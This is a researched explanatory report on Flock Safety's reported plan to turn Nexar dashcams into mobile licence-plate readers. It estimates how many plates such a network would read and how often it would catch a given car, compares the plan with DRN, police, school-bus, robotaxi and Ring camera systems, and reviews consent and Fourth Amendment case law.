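Researchers in New York have used Nexar's own images, which avoids relying on taxis as a stand-in for its drivers. For *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data* (2023), Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues searched 24,803,854 images from 2020 for police cars. They describe the images as coming from rideshare drivers. Their detector, trained on 9,449 labeled images, found police vehicles in 233,596 of them, or just under 1%. After correcting for the detector's errors, they estimated that the most heavily policed neighborhood had almost 20 times the police presence of the least.

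The main analysis used 20.8 million images taken between early October and mid-November. In those six weeks, Nexar's cars photographed 88% of the city's roads at least once and reached 99.6% of its census block groups, which usually have a few hundred to a few thousand residents. This is the strongest evidence that Nexar's drivers go almost everywhere in a big city, including residential streets far from Manhattan.

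But it took them six weeks, in a city with an unusually large number of rideshare drivers. The cameras may also have passed more than the sample shows, because Nexar shares only some of their images. An earlier batch from the same year contained nothing from Queens, the Bronx or Staten Island and too many images from Thursday nights. Nexar had chosen that sample, so the gaps may be poor evidence of where its drivers went. Franchi and colleagues call the sampling "somewhat opaque" and warn that drivers probably avoided protests, where there were many police.

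*Designing a User-centric Framework for Information Quality Ranking* (2024) reports similar coverage, with about 20 million Nexar images from 196 New York ZIP codes. But those images were taken from October 5 to November 15, 2020, almost exactly the dates of the main sample in the police study. The two projects probably used the same images, so they should not count as separate evidence.

In their 2025 study of blurred images, Franchi and colleagues looked for new images in 6,144 intervals of 15 minutes when their collection software was fully working. Only four intervals had none, all in the hour when the clocks went back. Nexar therefore has a view of some part of New York at practically any time of day, but a particular corner may go much longer without being photographed.

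The police study also shows that finding a type of vehicle is much easier than finding a particular one. New York's police cars have distinctive markings that a detector can recognize from a distance. The images were 1,280 pixels wide, so with a 120-degree lens, a plate 15 feet away would span about 41 pixels, or 6 per character. Many plates would have been illegible even without the blur.

### How many cars a dashcam meets

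The number of oncoming cars a dashcam meets depends on how closely they are spaced. Suppose there are k cars per mile in the opposing lanes, all driving at the same speed as the dashcam. While the dashcam drives one mile, they drive one mile toward it, so it meets every car that was within two miles when it started, or 2k cars.

If the oncoming cars drive at speed u and the dashcam at speed v, the number of cars it meets per mile becomes k × (1 + u ÷ v). A slow dashcam passing fast traffic meets more cars per mile because it takes longer to cover each mile.

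Traffic volume and speed determine the average spacing between cars. If 600 cars an hour pass a point at 15 miles an hour, each mile of road holds 600 ÷ 15 = 40 cars.

| Road | Cars an hour, each way | Speed (miles an hour) | Cars per mile, each way | Oncoming cars met per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city street | 600 | 15 | 40 | 80 |
| Suburban main road | 600 | 40 | 15 | 30 |
| Rural road | 25 | 50 | 0.5 | 1 |

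These traffic levels are made up but ordinary. The city street carries only 24 times as much traffic as the rural road, but a dashcam there meets 80 times as many cars because the slower speed packs them closer together.

#### Which plates face the camera

Georgia requires only rear plates, so a forward-facing dashcam there would miss the plates of nearly all oncoming cars. It would mainly read the plates of cars driving ahead of it and of some parked cars.

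A dashcam can easily read the plates of cars ahead, but it encounters few of them. If traffic in the next lane has 20 cars per mile and moves 10% slower than the dashcam, the dashcam overtakes only two cars per mile. It might also follow one or two different cars in that distance as vehicles turn off or change lanes, but it could instead stay behind the same truck for 20 miles and get only one useful plate.

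Parked cars are far more numerous. A street with cars parked along the curb might have 120 per mile on each side, after allowing for driveways, crossings and empty spaces. On a two-way street, the cars parked on the driver's own side face the same way as the dashcam, so it films their rear plates as it approaches. The cars across the street face the other way, so it films only their front bumpers.

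Cars parked close together also hide each other's plates. Suppose there is a four-foot gap between bumpers and the plate is eight feet to the side of the dashcam. The car behind blocks the view until the dashcam is about 11 feet away, and the plate leaves the view of a 120-degree lens at just under 5 feet. At 30 miles an hour, the plate is visible for about 0.14 seconds, or four frames of ordinary video. With a two-foot gap, the plate barely appears.

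This and darkness could easily make three-quarters of the near-side plates unreadable. On a street with a full curb, that would leave about 30 readable plates per mile on parked cars, still several times as many as on the cars ahead. The average would be much lower, because most driving is on roads with few or no parked cars. A dashcam that reads 300 plates an hour at 30 miles an hour averages 10 per mile, which seems reasonable for a mix of streets.

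A rear-facing camera could read the rear plates of oncoming cars after they pass. At a combined speed of 60 miles an hour, a car goes from 15 feet behind the camera to 30 feet behind it in 0.17 seconds, or about five frames, which might be enough to read the plate in daylight. But Nexar's rideshare package has a road camera and an interior camera, and an interior camera records passengers much better than the road behind them.

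In a state that requires front plates, a forward camera could read oncoming cars and parked cars on both sides of the street. The same network would therefore read more plates in California than in Georgia, where Flock was presenting it.

### The chance of seeing a particular car

Police looking for one car care about how often Nexar's cameras would read its plate. If the reads come at random, at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of at least one in T days is

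1 − e^(−λT).

For a parked car, λ is the number of vehicles that use the street in a day, times the share of them with Nexar cameras, times the chance that a pass produces a read. Nationally, that share is about 1 in 2,800. If half the passes are on the car's side of the street and a quarter of those capture a legible plate, one pass in eight produces a read.

Nexar's share of traffic surely varies by place, but nobody has published local figures. The table assumes it is five times the national average in a busy city center, where rideshare cars gather, and one-fifth of the average in a rural county. It also assumes the car stays parked on the street for the whole period.

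| Where the car is parked | Vehicles passing a day | One day | One week | 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy city center | 10,000 | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Quiet residential street, average Nexar share | 300 | 1% | 9% | 33% |
| Rural county | 100 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% |

In the city center, about 18 Nexar cars pass each day, and police would probably find an abandoned stolen car within a day or two. On the quiet street, a Nexar car comes by about once every nine days. In the rural county, one comes by about once every four or five months, and a parked car there is more likely to be in a driveway, where its plate is too far from the road to read.

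The results depend heavily on who has the cameras. If all 350,000 were in the cars of full-time drivers covering 2,700 miles a month, as Flock's wording implied, Nexar's mileage would be more than nine times higher. The chance of a plate read on the quiet street within 30 days would rise from 33% to 98%.

The merger with Nauto could also increase coverage. Nauto says the combined company collects more than 300 million miles a month. If three times the mileage meant three times the passes on the quiet street, the 30-day chance would be about 70%. The chance could be higher because delivery vans visit residential streets more than most vehicles do, or lower because much of Nauto's mileage comes from trucks on highways.

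Moving cars are harder to catch in Georgia because the dashcam usually has to be behind them. Suppose someone drives 10 miles a day in the busy center and has three different cars behind them on each mile, or 30 cars a day. Even if every Nexar camera in those cars could read the plate, the chance of a read would be about 5% a day and 80% over 30 days. A rural driver who covers 30 miles a day, with a new car behind them every five miles, would have about a 1% chance over 30 days.

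In a state that requires front plates, the city driver would also pass about 800 oncoming cars in those 10 miles. If a forward-facing dashcam could read a quarter of the front plates it passed, the daily chance would rise from 5% to 34%.

The formula overestimates coverage when applied to a whole city at its average rate. A car next door to an Uber driver gets read many times, while one in a parking garage may never be read, and the extra reads of the first car don't help find the second. The same problem reduced the Beijing taxis' coverage from 85% to half.

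### Following a car and finding its home

A network of moving cameras can record most of a city's streets without being able to follow a car through them. Because streets don't move, a single pass at any time is enough to cover one. Following a car requires cameras to be near it repeatedly within minutes.

Dashcams would have added little to Flock's fixed cameras for tracking a suspect across Atlanta. The city driver in the example has a 5% chance of one read on a given day but only about a 0.1% chance of two. A single read shows where the car was, but reconstructing even part of a trip takes at least two. The man whose commute Rose and Hurley described passed 22 fixed cameras in six miles, twice a day.

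Moving cameras would have been better than fixed ones at showing where people live. An average car covers about 30 miles a day, so it is parked for around 23 hours, many of them at or near home. A dashcam that passes during those hours records the plate and, almost as reliably, the address. Fixed cameras on main roads can suggest which neighborhood a driver lives in, based on when the car passes, but they rarely capture the house.

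One read on a residential street doesn't prove much, because the driver could be visiting a friend. Two or more reads in the same place are better evidence, and the chance of getting them depends on how long Flock keeps the records. For a car that is always parked on the quiet street in the example, the chance of at least two reads is:

- 0.4% if Flock keeps them for seven days
- 6% if it keeps them for 30 days
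- 96% if it keeps them for a year

If Flock's new seven-day default had applied to dashcam reads, it would therefore have protected most people on quiet streets from this kind of inference. A one-year exception would have removed nearly all of that protection. In a busy center, the cameras could have collected a dozen or more reads of a car parked on the street even in seven days. Nobody has said what retention period the companies had in mind for Nexar's reads.

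Nexar trims its drivers' trips to hide where they live. Their neighbors would have had no such protection, because plate reads would have recorded the neighbors' cars parked at home.

### Compared with Flock's fixed cameras

At 10 readable plates per mile, Nexar's 100 million miles would produce about a billion reads a month, which would have added about 5% to Flock's 20 billion. The estimate could be several times too high or too low, because nobody has measured how many plates a Nexar camera can read.

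| | Flock's fixed cameras | Nexar's dashcams |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cameras | Over 120,000 | 350,000 |
| Reads a month | 20 billion | About 1 billion |
| Reads per camera a month | About 167,000 | About 2,900 |

On these figures, one fixed camera produces as many reads as 58 dashcams, and all 350,000 dashcams produce as many as 6,000 fixed cameras. At the price Washington, D.C., paid, 6,000 fixed cameras would cost Flock's customers about $30 million a year. Much of the plan's apparent scale came from calling the dashcams rideshare devices. If every dashcam had belonged to a full-time driver, they would have produced about 9.5 billion reads, nearly half of Flock's total.

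The difference is just as large within Georgia. If 3% of Nexar's driving is in the state, its dashcams cover about 3 million miles there each month and would produce about 30 million reads. At Flock's national average, Gwinnett County's 1,100 Flock cameras would produce about 184 million, so this one suburban county may already collect about six times as many reads as Nexar's cameras would have statewide.

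The number of reads alone understates how useful the dashcams would have been to police. A fixed camera records the same commuters every morning, so most of its 167,000 reads add little to earlier ones. A dashcam's read of a stolen car behind an apartment building could help police more than thousands of those reads. But dashcams spend most of their time on busy roads, where Flock is most likely to have cameras already, and Nexar drivers would least often pass the back streets and rural roads that have no fixed cameras.

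## Plate readers already mounted on moving vehicles

Repossession agents and police officers in the United States have used license plate readers on moving cars for years. Their systems give a better idea of how Flock's plan might have worked than the one-sentence description of it on a slide.

### Digital Recognition Network

The system most like the Nexar plan belongs to Digital Recognition Network (DRN), a company in Fort Worth, Texas. Its cameras are mounted on the cars and tow trucks of repossession agents, who take back vehicles when borrowers stop paying. When a camera reads the plate of a car marked for repossession, the agent gets an alert, much as police do from a hot list. DRN also stores the plate reads of all other cars.

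Joseph Cox, who later broke the Nexar story, investigated DRN for Vice in the 2019 article *This Company Built a Private Surveillance Network. We Tracked Someone With It*. According to a contract he obtained, DRN's network had more than 600 "affiliates" and 9 billion scans. DRN paid affiliates a monthly bonus for collecting plates, and its website listed a set of four cameras for $15,000. Equipping 350,000 cars at that price would cost more than $5 billion, which Flock could have avoided by using Nexar's existing dashcams.

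DRN collected its scans over about ten years, an average of 75 million a month, or 125,000 per affiliate. A Nexar camera would make an estimated 2,900 reads a month, so it would take about 43 dashcams to match one affiliate. The comparison is rough because an affiliate is a business and may run several vehicles. Affiliates' equipment is also much better suited to reading plates. DRN advertises cameras that work at highway speeds, day and night, with up to four on each vehicle.

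Repossession agents also choose their routes to find particular cars. According to Jalopnik's *As Repossessions Rise, License Plate Readers Aren't Just For Cops Anymore*, they go to a borrower's home, workplace and other addresses from the credit report. Agents in a video Jalopnik describes admit that they favor low-income neighborhoods, so DRN probably has more reads from those areas. Nexar's reads would instead have clustered where people order rides and deliveries. Some agents hide the cameras inside ordinary-looking cars, so people on the street are no more likely to notice them than a dashcam.

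#### Tracing one car

Cox gave a private investigator the plate number of someone who had consented to the test. The search returned dozens of sightings over several years, each with a photo, a time and GPS coordinates. They showed the car outside its owner's house, elsewhere in the owner's city and in another state, where the owner was visiting family. Some were a few weeks old. The owner confirmed that the photos showed the right car and called the results "creepy".

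The test covered only one car, but that car was probably not unusual. Nine billion scans is about 30 for each of the country's nearly 300 million vehicles, so dozens of sightings is close to the average. The scans must be spread very unevenly, though, and a car kept in a garage in a rich suburb may have hardly any.

At a billion reads a month, Nexar's dashcams would have matched DRN's ten-year total in nine months. But Flock would normally have deleted reads after 30 days, so the system would have held about three Nexar reads of the average car at any time. DRN could follow a car across years and state lines largely because it had kept its old reads.

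DRN's software also guessed what kind of place each read came from. The narrator of a training video that Cox obtained says the system assumes a car seen during the day is at work and a car seen between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. is at home. That rule fails for anyone who works nights, but it shows how a company can turn scattered reads of parked cars into a likely home address.

#### Who can search DRN's reads

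DRN charged $20 to look up a plate and $70 for a "live alert", which emailed the customer when a camera next recorded the car. More than 1,000 accounts had access, and several people in an organization could share an account. Insurers used the reads to check whether customers lived where they had insured their cars. DRN also resold access to other companies, including one that served private investigators. In August 2026, Jalopnik listed parking management and marketing among the uses.

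DRN had limited control over what its customers did. Its contract prohibited them from giving reporters access, so the investigator who helped Cox appears to have broken the rules by running the search. When DRN suspected misuse, the contract gave the customer 30 days to fix any correctable breach before DRN cut off access. An executive at its sister company, Vigilant Solutions, told a Texas city council that some clients had handed out access "where they shouldn't have".

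Vigilant sells plate readers to police and is now part of Motorola Solutions, a large police supplier. Jalopnik reports that police don't need a warrant to search the plate reads DRN's affiliates collect, and that DRN's private customers don't receive the reads police collect. This is the strongest precedent for the Nexar plan because privately owned cars record plates all day and police can search the results. Drivers in California brought a class action against DRN in 2021 under the state's plate-reader law (SFGATE, 2024).

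### Police cars

Police have had plate readers in patrol cars for years too, though often in only a few cars per department. An executive at Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, said in Police Magazine that the company had priced its in-car camera system, Fleet 3, so that a department could put plate readers in every car. Fleet 3 can read plates across several lanes at closing speeds of up to 140 miles an hour, according to Government Fleet.

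Sacramento's police equipped every patrol car with plate readers. According to the Sacramento Police Department's *AXON Fleet 3 Training* (2024), installation began on January 31, 2024, and would take two or three months, and officers had to acknowledge each plate match. An officer who gets an alert from a reader in the patrol car is often close enough to check the plate by eye. An Uber driver could not have done that for Flock. A dispatcher would have had to send a patrol car, and a moving vehicle might be miles away by the time it arrived.

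Motorola's in-car cameras are a better precedent for turning an existing dashcam into a plate reader. Motorola Solutions (2020) added plate reading to a line of police dashcams already shipped to more than 3,500 agencies. The software that searched for wanted plates ran on the patrol car's computer, and a dashcam in an Uber driver's car has no such computer to use. The upgrade also worked only with certain camera models. Nexar would probably have faced the same limit, since its cameras range from 1080p to 4K.

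Motorola Solutions sells a mobile plate reader for patrol cars called the L5M. DRN, a private business that collects plate data, offers repossession agents a camera system with the same model name. At least in this case, the police and DRN seem to be using much the same equipment.

#### Flock's partnership with Axon

Flock has already made footage from Axon's vehicle-mounted Fleet 3 cameras searchable. Axon bought a minority stake in Flock before Fleet 3 launched, and its sales team helped Flock reach police departments, according to Defense Daily. Flock Safety's *What Does "Open" Really Mean?* (2025) says Flock processed the footage with its software for recognizing vehicle details and let customers search the results in Flock. Axon's own software read the plates. Flock says Axon had no way to recognize other vehicle details or search the plate reads.

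Nexar could have taken Axon's place in a similar arrangement with Flock. Nexar's cameras would have supplied plate reads or video, and Flock would have described the cars and let police search for them. Flock's partnership with Axon makes the software side of that plan believable.

It also isn't clear where Flock's software ran. Flock Safety's *Axon Plans to Sever APIs With Flock* (2025) says the company's technology was "integrated into" the Fleet 3 devices, which suggests it ran on the camera. It later describes processing "footage from Axon", which sounds more like a server. The difference would have mattered for Nexar because of the cost of uploading video.

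The partnership broke down on January 31, 2025, when Flock announced that Axon was cutting off the connection. The companies had signed an expanded agreement five months earlier. Flock said Axon gave no reason beyond its "best interests". Competition is a more likely explanation. Both companies now sell plate readers, drones and software for police command centers. Stanley and Yu (2026) argue in *Surveillance, Profits, and the Police* that both want to provide the "operating system" on which a police department runs.

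Axon planned to stop supporting new customers of both companies on July 24, 2025. A few weeks later, Flock put Nexar's dashcams in its Georgia presentation. Flock may have been looking for another source of moving cameras because it was losing one, although nobody at the company has said so. The loss was not complete, since Los Angeles police were still using Flock to view reads from Axon's patrol-car cameras in August and September.

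Flock had another partner for police cars, Getac, which makes rugged computers and video equipment. Getac's in-car cameras feed directly into Flock's software, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Getac partners with Flock Safety to deliver public safety solutions*. According to Getac's manual, an administrator sets this up by ticking a box to send plate-reader data and entering the department's Flock account details. Jalopnik is right that Flock doesn't sell a mobile plate reader of its own, but it can use other companies' readers.

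Axon now also threatens Flock's fixed-camera business. WNYC's *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* reports that Longmont, Colorado, followed Denver in signing with a competitor in 2026. A city that cancels its Flock contract over privacy may end up with another company's plate readers, possibly in every patrol car.

### School buses

In May 2026, 404 Media's *‘BusPatrol’ Put AI Cameras in Tens of Thousands of School Buses* reported another plan to turn a private company's cameras into moving plate readers. BusPatrol's cameras record drivers who illegally pass a stopped school bus. Leaked documents described a plan for the cameras to read the plate of every vehicle the bus passes and to let police search the results.

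The leaked documents name Axon, Flock's main rival, as BusPatrol's partner, and there is no evidence of a deal between BusPatrol and Flock. The Next Web's article about the Nexar plan calls the BusPatrol arrangement "similar", which readers could take to mean that Flock was involved. The documents also show that Flock wasn't the only company interested in privately run vehicles. Within a year of the Georgia presentation, Axon was working with BusPatrol, which had cameras on tens of thousands of them.

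The Next Web also overstates the case by saying that the arrangement is already in use. Reason's *Leaked Plans Show School Buses Could Become Roaming Surveillance Vehicles* (2026) reports that BusPatrol was testing plate reading on one bus in late May and planned to have 100 of the cameras running by the end of June. A source told 404 Media that a new investor was pressing the company to find other revenue. It is unknown whether BusPatrol reached 100 or ended the trial.

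BusPatrol has since tried to distance itself from plate readers. *Privacy, Security, and School Bus Safety*, an undated Q&A from the company, says its system does not record every vehicle a bus passes and that police can see only the evidence for a possible violation. Those answers concern BusPatrol's existing stop-arm cameras, and the Q&A doesn't mention the trial or rule out a separate product.

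BusPatrol's *The Nation’s Most Trusted Infrastructure, Now Powering Public Safety* makes police a very different offer. It advertises "live and historical bus location and video" and a connection to Axon that would cover roads previously in a "digital blind spot". A system that gives police only evidence of drivers passing a stopped bus could not provide all that. BusPatrol may reserve the wider access for certain customers, or it may be advertising something it hasn't launched.

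Ordinary cameras are spreading on school buses. Insurance Journal's *Connecticut Towns Installing License Plate Reading Cameras on School Buses* (2026) reports that New Haven put them on more than 300 buses and recorded 12,000 incidents within months. BusPatrol says the cameras record only when the bus has stopped with its warning lights on and its stop arm out, so they are not plate readers in the sense used for Flock's cameras, although the headline calls them that.

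If BusPatrol switched to continuous reading, it could cover some residential streets much better than Nexar, because a school bus takes the same streets every morning and afternoon. BusPatrol says it has equipped more than 40,000 buses and that North American school buses together travel 24 million miles a day. If there are about half a million buses, BusPatrol's share is roughly 2 million miles a day, or 40 million in a month of school, which is less than half of Nexar's mileage.

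A Nexar car would pass along the quiet street in the earlier example about once every nine days, while a school bus serving it would pass at least ten times in a school week. If one pass in eight produced a read, as assumed for the dashcams, the bus would have about a 70% chance of recording a particular parked car during the week, compared with 9% for Nexar. The bus would miss cars whose owners had already left for work, and it would never visit many other streets.

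### Robotaxis and doorbells

Police can also use private cameras without building a record of everyone's plates. Waymo's driverless taxis carry cameras all around the vehicle, and Los Angeles police investigating a hit-and-run requested and obtained one taxi's video of it. 404 Media's *LAPD Publishes Crime Footage It Got From a Waymo Driverless Car* describes the clip, which police posted on YouTube to ask for help identifying the driver of another car.

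In 2025, Waymo said it would reject police requests made without a warrant, court order or other valid legal demand. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company would also challenge or narrow some requests, according to Gizmodo's *Waymo Says You're Not Getting Its Footage Without a Warrant*. Waymo owns the cars and runs the service, so it can apply one rule to its whole fleet. Nexar's cameras belong to drivers and fleet operators, who could give police their own recordings regardless of Nexar's policy.

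Waymo's promise to demand a warrant doesn't stop the company from volunteering information to the police. Michigan Public's *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (2026) reported that in July 2026, Waymo alerted police in San Mateo, California, to suspected criminal activity in one of its cars, and officers apprehended two teenagers.

#### Flock and Ring

Flock's planned partnership with Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, also depended on people who had bought cameras for their own protection. The companies announced it in October 2025, two months after the Georgia presentation. It would have let police using Flock ask for video through Ring's Community Requests feature. Camera owners near the scene of an investigation could then have decided whether to share any.

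Ring and Flock canceled the plan on February 12, 2026. In a statement quoted by FlowingData (2026), Ring said the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". It added that the connection had never launched and no customer's video had gone to Flock. Security Systems News' *Amazon Ring and Flock Safety cancel partnership* instead emphasized the public criticism and a "Super Bowl misstep".

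A commercial shown only days before the cancellation promoted a feature that uses Ring cameras to find lost dogs. Many viewers saw it as an advertisement for mass surveillance. The feature had nothing to do with Flock, and Ring did not give the commercial as a reason for its decision (Fortune, 2026). Flock later told Fortune that it hadn't known the commercial was coming.

Both explanations could be true, since a difficult project is easier to drop when it is also unpopular. But techyes' *Ring flock partnership breakup does not fix problems*, a copy of an article from The Verge, notes that police requests for video continued through Ring's Community Requests, using Axon's evidence system. If Ring objected to anything, it was probably the difficulty of adding Flock or the bad publicity, not helping police obtain video.

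Ring's assurance that no customer video had reached Flock was also more specific than Flock's "never executed" statement about Nexar.

### How the Nexar plan compares

| System | Who owns the camera | Does the person using it know what it collects? | Continuous or on request | Who can search | Did it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN | Mostly repossession businesses | Yes | Continuous | Repossession agents, insurers, investigators and police | Yes |
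| Axon and Motorola police cars | Police | Yes | Continuous | Police | Yes |
| BusPatrol's plate-reading plan | Probably BusPatrol | Unknown | Continuous | Police, probably through Axon | One-bus trial, according to the leak |
| Waymo | Waymo | There is no driver | Police request video of an incident | Waymo; police receive clips | Yes |
| Ring and Flock | Camera owners | Yes, and they choose what to share | On request | Police would have received only shared video | No |
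| Nexar and Flock | Drivers and fleets | Unknown | Probably continuous | Police, through Flock | No, according to Flock |

Nearly all the technical parts of the Nexar plan have precedents. DRN built a national network from private cars, Motorola turned dashcams it had already sold into plate readers, and Flock made Axon's moving cameras searchable. None of these companies read plates with cheap cameras that ordinary drivers had aimed at the road for their own reasons, so the precedents are better evidence that Flock could have built the software than that the reads would have been good.

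Whether such systems go ahead seems to depend more on who owns the cameras than on the technology. The two kinds that run at scale use equipment that police or repossession businesses installed to find cars. None of the plans to put existing cameras on school buses, front doors and windshields to a new use is reported to have got beyond a trial. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but in each, people had accepted the cameras for one purpose and could object when a company proposed another.

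Repossession agents have good reason to cooperate with DRN, because they earn a bonus for the reads and a fee for the cars. They also know that the cameras are there to collect plates. Someone who buys a Nexar dashcam wants evidence after a crash or protection from a passenger's false complaint. Nexar's terms might have allowed it to use the images for something else, but they would not have given the driver a reason to want that.

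The driver would also have given up some privacy. When a dashcam reads a plate, the record shows where the other car was and, within a few yards, where the dashcam was. Flock could have hidden the driver's identity from police searching the reads, but a prosecutor who wanted to use a read in court might have needed to know which camera took it. The driver could then have become a witness in a case about a stranger's car.

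## What law and consent would have allowed

Nexar's drivers would have had better legal grounds for objecting to the Flock plan than the people whose plates they recorded. Drivers have a contract with Nexar and written promises about privacy. The owner of a parked car has neither, and American law gives people little privacy in what anyone on the street can see.

### Could Nexar have bound its drivers?

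Courts usually enforce an app's terms if users had a fair chance to read them before accepting. Nexar's rideshare contract lets the company use recordings for any purpose, so Nexar would have had a reasonable defense if subscribers to that plan had sued. But courts also tend to interpret unclear terms in the user's favor when the company wrote them. A driver could have pointed to Nexar's later promises to anonymize shared images and to keep its network from becoming a police tracking tool.

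Those promises would have mattered more under consumer-protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. Since a 2004 case against Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, its position has been that a company needs express consent before it puts data it already holds to a materially different use, and that rewriting the privacy policy is not enough. Searching drivers' old backups for plates would clearly have been such a use. Reading plates only in new video would have been easier to defend, but Nexar would first have had to withdraw its promises and tell drivers what had changed.

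The FTC applied this thinking to cars in January 2025, when it accused General Motors of collecting and selling drivers' location and driving data without properly informed consent. Those drivers had signed up for a feature of their car, and the company found another use for the data. The main difference is that General Motors sold information about its own customers, while plate reads are mostly about people other than the dashcam's owner. California's privacy rules also require consent for uses that customers would not reasonably expect, and few people who buy a dashcam for crash evidence expect it to look for wanted cars.

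Nexar would therefore probably have needed to ask drivers for consent in plain words on the app's screen. That could have made the network much smaller. If one driver in ten had agreed, the chance of recording a car parked on the quiet residential street in the earlier example within 30 days would have fallen from 33% to about 4%. Nexar could have persuaded more drivers to agree by paying them, as DRN pays repossession agents. A delivery company could also have agreed for its whole fleet.

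### Riders and the route of the car

Uber and Lyft generally allow dashcams where local law does, make drivers responsible for any required notice or consent, and forbid them from posting recordings of riders online. These rules are about riders' images, so a driver whose camera read other cars' plates probably would not have broken them. Either company could have banned the practice by changing its rules, without a new law.

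Laws on recording conversations would not have stopped the plan either, because a plate reader pointed at the road needs no sound or view of the cabin. Georgia requires the consent of only one person in a conversation, while California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential.

The reads could still have exposed riders, because each one would have located the dashcam as well as the other car. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order* (2026), a ruling on Flock cameras in Norfolk, describes a search that returns every photograph one camera took in a given period. Run on a dashcam instead of a camera on a pole, that search would map the driver's day as well as list passing cars, with a point about every 530 feet at the rate of reads assumed earlier. Unless Flock hid which camera took each read, anyone who knew where a rider got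 in could follow the trip to its end.

### Carpenter and privately collected data

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, and police usually need a warrant to search for evidence. Under the third-party doctrine, people long had little protection for information they had given to a company. The Supreme Court limited that doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* in 2018. Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone-company records without a warrant. The records contained 12,898 locations, about 101 a day. The Court held 5 to 4 that obtaining them was a search because they could reveal the whole of the man's movements. The majority said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras, a statement that has since helped cities defend plate readers.

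In June 2026, the Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a bank robber whom police identified through Google's location data. Obtaining the data was a search even though it covered only two hours (ZwillGen, *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches*, 2026). Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a 6–3 majority, held that people keep their privacy even when they opt into Google's location history (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Dashcam drivers could make a similar argument about their own routes, since they too would have agreed to share data with a company rather than with the police.

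In both cases, a private company collected the data for its own reasons, and the search happened when police obtained it. So private ownership of the dashcams would not have been enough to decide the question in Flock's favor. But police in those cases used legal demands, whereas Flock's customers pay for access. Courts have not settled whether police need a warrant to buy location data that they would need a warrant to demand.

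A court could also treat the collection itself as police work. The Fourth Amendment normally does not apply to a private party unless that party acts as the government's agent. To decide whether it does, federal courts covering Georgia ask whether officials knew of and accepted the private conduct, and whether the private party meant to help the officials. Pacific Legal Foundation's *A can of spray paint is not an argument* argues that Flock becomes the government's agent when a city hires it to run cameras.

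That argument is stronger for plate reads made for Flock than for ordinary Nexar video, because the reads would have been made mainly for police, while drivers record the video for themselves. A useful precedent comes from Baltimore, where a private company flew camera planes over the city under a contract with the police. In 2021, the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia and Maryland, ruled that accessing the resulting record of people's movements was a search. However, Baltimore had hired the company, while Flock might have added the dashcams to its network without any city asking.

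### The Norfolk case

Two drivers represented by the Institute for Justice, Lee Schmidt and Crystal Arrington, sued Norfolk over its 176 Flock cameras. In four and a half months, the cameras photographed Schmidt's car about 475 times and Arrington's about 325 times. The drivers argued that the cameras tracked everyone in the city without a warrant. Norfolk answered that the cameras stood in only 75 clusters, in a city of 66 square miles with more than 1,700 miles of road, and that they could not follow anyone home.

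Judge Mark Davis ruled for Norfolk on January 27, 2026. He accepted that the drivers could sue over the photographs, even though police had never looked up either plate outside the lawsuit. But he found no violation. According to the Policing Project's *Amicus Brief in Schmidt v. City of Norfolk*, his reason was that the cameras did not capture the whole of people's movements. He thought a larger system might someday be a violation.

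The drivers appealed to the Fourth Circuit and set out their case on April 13 in *Opening Brief of Appellants* (Soyfer and Frommer, 2026). The appeal still appears to be pending. The ACLU's *Schmidt v. Norfolk* describes a supporting brief arguing that the judges should consider the connected databases police can search, as well as one city's cameras.

#### A split among judges

Later rulings conflict. At the start of October 2026, Judge Sara Hill in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a Flock search in *United States v. Kyle*. Reason's *Despite a notable victory in Oklahoma, legal challenges to Flock cameras* (2026) reports that a deputy had looked up a car only because it had California plates. He gave "traffic violation" and "investigation" as his reasons, though he had seen no violation. The search returned more than 50 sightings of the car from several states in one month.

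In November, Judge Bill Lewis in Alabama rejected Hill's reasoning. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that a court "may not speculate" about what Flock might later be able to do. The words come from a 2024 Virginia ruling that Davis had quoted for nearly the opposite reason, to warn against applying approvals of current cameras to future ones. Alabama and Georgia are in the same federal circuit, so Lewis's opinion might carry some weight with a judge in Atlanta, but it would not be binding.

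Reason found that courts have almost uniformly sided with the police on plate readers, and Davis reached the same conclusion in January. Tokson (2026), in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use*, argues that recent cases point toward the readers being unconstitutional. That may turn out to be right, but the headline overstates how many courts have ruled that way. The day after Hill's ruling, a California judge dismissed a suit over San Jose's more than 500 readers, holding that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy on public streets, according to Menconi (2026), in *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*. The challengers appealed in November, according to Cedar News' *Civil liberties groups appeal San Jose ALPR court loss* (2026).

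Another federal appeals court could rule before the Fourth Circuit does. Crocker (2026), in *We’re Asking an Appeals Court to Require a Warrant for ALPR Searches*, describes a brief in *United States v. Sturdivant*, a case about a suspect police tracked with plate readers.

| Case | Records | Locations | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* | Phone company | About 101 a day for 127 days | Yes |
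| *Chatrie* | Google | Two hours of data | Yes |
| Norfolk | City's Flock cameras | 2 to 3 a day for each driver | No |
| *Kyle* | Flock cameras in several states | More than 50 in a month | Yes |
| City driver in the earlier Georgia example | Nexar alone | 1 or 2 in a month | No court has ruled |

The split is easier to understand from the other facts of the cases than from the number of sightings, since Hill found a search with fewer than two sightings a day and Davis found none with two or three. In Oklahoma, a deputy had looked up the driver, and the results crossed state lines. The Norfolk plaintiffs challenged the whole system without any such lookup of their own plates.

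#### What moving cameras would change

The low number of dashcam sightings alone would have helped Flock's side. One or two sightings a month fall far short of a record of someone's whole movements, and they would add little to the 60 to 90 that Norfolk's cameras collect in a month.

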